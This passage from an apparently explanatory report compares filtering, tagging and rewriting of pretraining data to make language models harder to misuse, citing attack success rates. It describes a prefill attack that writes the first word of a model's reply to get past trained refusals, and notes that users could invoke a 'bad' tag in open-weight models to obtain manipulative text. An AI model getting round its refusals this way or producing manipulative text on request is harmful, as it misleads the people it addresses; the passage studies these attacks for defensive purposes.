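| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse, and each later addition helped. Moral education brought the smallest improvement in the sequence, 5.1 points, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest. The size of each improvement also depends on the order, since an early addition has more room to help than a late one. Models trained on the data without tags averaged between 42.7 and 43.5 per cent on general tests. Adding the tags only in post-training left the success rate at about 30 per cent.

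Rewriting did worse than filtering in an artificial setting. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on facts about which drugs cause which outcomes. The models were supposed to describe a drug's effects but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers tried to get around this refusal by writing the first word of the model's reply. The attack succeeded 30.6 per cent of the time when statements that went from a harm to its cause had been filtered out of the training data, and 43 per cent of the time when they had been rewritten as warnings.

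A filtered model could still work backwards from permitted statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Removing every mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated successful attacks, but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 per cent. A model might likewise use honest text about what people fear to work out how to frighten readers.

Filtering combined with a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each short passage worked best in this test. It cut the success rate to 7.6 per cent and kept accuracy at 75 per cent. In a larger experiment with real web text, verdicts also made a model better at recognising unsafe text.

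The position of the tag probably matters. When the tag comes before a passage, the model learns to predict the text from the tag, p(text | tag), which helps it write differently depending on the tag. Putting the tag after the passage trains the model to predict the tag from the text, p(tag | text), so it practices recognizing manipulation. A developer could use both positions.

### Deletion, tagging and rewriting compared

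All three treatments need a label for every document, and the table compares what happens after that.

| | Deletion | Tagging | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further cost | Almost none | Small, for the extra markers | High, because a model must write new text for each flagged document |
| Effect of wrongly flagging a harmless document | The model never sees it | The model sees it with a misleading marker | The rewriter may add errors or flatten its style |
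| Knowledge kept | Only what other documents repeat | Nearly all | Most, if the rewriter is accurate |
| Examples of manipulation kept | Those the classifier missed | All | All with an added critique, few with a paraphrase |
| Ways of failing | Gaps in knowledge, weaker recognition | Post-training weakens the tags, or users ask for the "bad" one | Invented details, or deception in calmer words |
| Tested on | Toxicity, harmful requests, dangerous knowledge | Toxicity, personal information, code style, harmful requests | Toxicity, harmful requests |

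Wrong labels are likely to be common. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of documents were manipulative, the classifier flagged 65,000 documents in a million, and three quarters of those were harmless. At that rate, a developer with 6.5 billion documents would have to rewrite about 420 million, including more than 300 million that needed no change. Tagging would put the "bad" marker on the same harmless documents, but the model could still learn their facts. However, when prompted with the "good" marker, the model might become less likely to write text like those documents, such as histories that quote propaganda.

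Classifiers can make surprising mistakes. One model that Maini and colleagues tried gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4, listing self-harm and radiation as reasons, because the article contained a joke about the sun. A rewriter that relied on this score might have added an irrelevant warning about suicide.

Rewriters introduce errors. Maini and colleagues report that their model rewrote a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and a child. The child describes people "hanging from trees", although the original mentions no trees. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that the rewrites in public datasets of toxic text often change the writer's stance. In a political column, such a change could reverse the argument.

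A model may stop responding to tags if post-training never uses them. Gao and colleagues did not study how their address tags interact with post-training. Maini and colleagues included tagged examples in post-training, and Li, Tang and colleagues included verdicts, so neither experiment shows whether a model would keep responding to tags if post-training left them out.

Users may also request manipulative text by putting the "bad" tag in their prompts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the tag, but not once it has published the model's parameters. Anyone could then use the tag, which would be convenient, though users can already get manipulative text from many models by describing it.

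None of these experiments pretrained a model on documents tagged or rewritten for manipulation. The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* cover deception and disinformation, but the success rates above are for all harmful requests combined. The work on neutralising rewrote biased wording to improve the text, not to train a language model on the result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing dishonest text, using definitions that were false but neutrally worded.

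An experiment with the matched plain and manipulative documents proposed earlier could fill this gap. Researchers could train one model on both kinds with tags, a second on the same documents with the manipulative half rewritten, and a third on the plain half alone, then compare the advice each gives. Adding articles that mislead only by omission would show whether the treatments reduce deception or only make it more polite.
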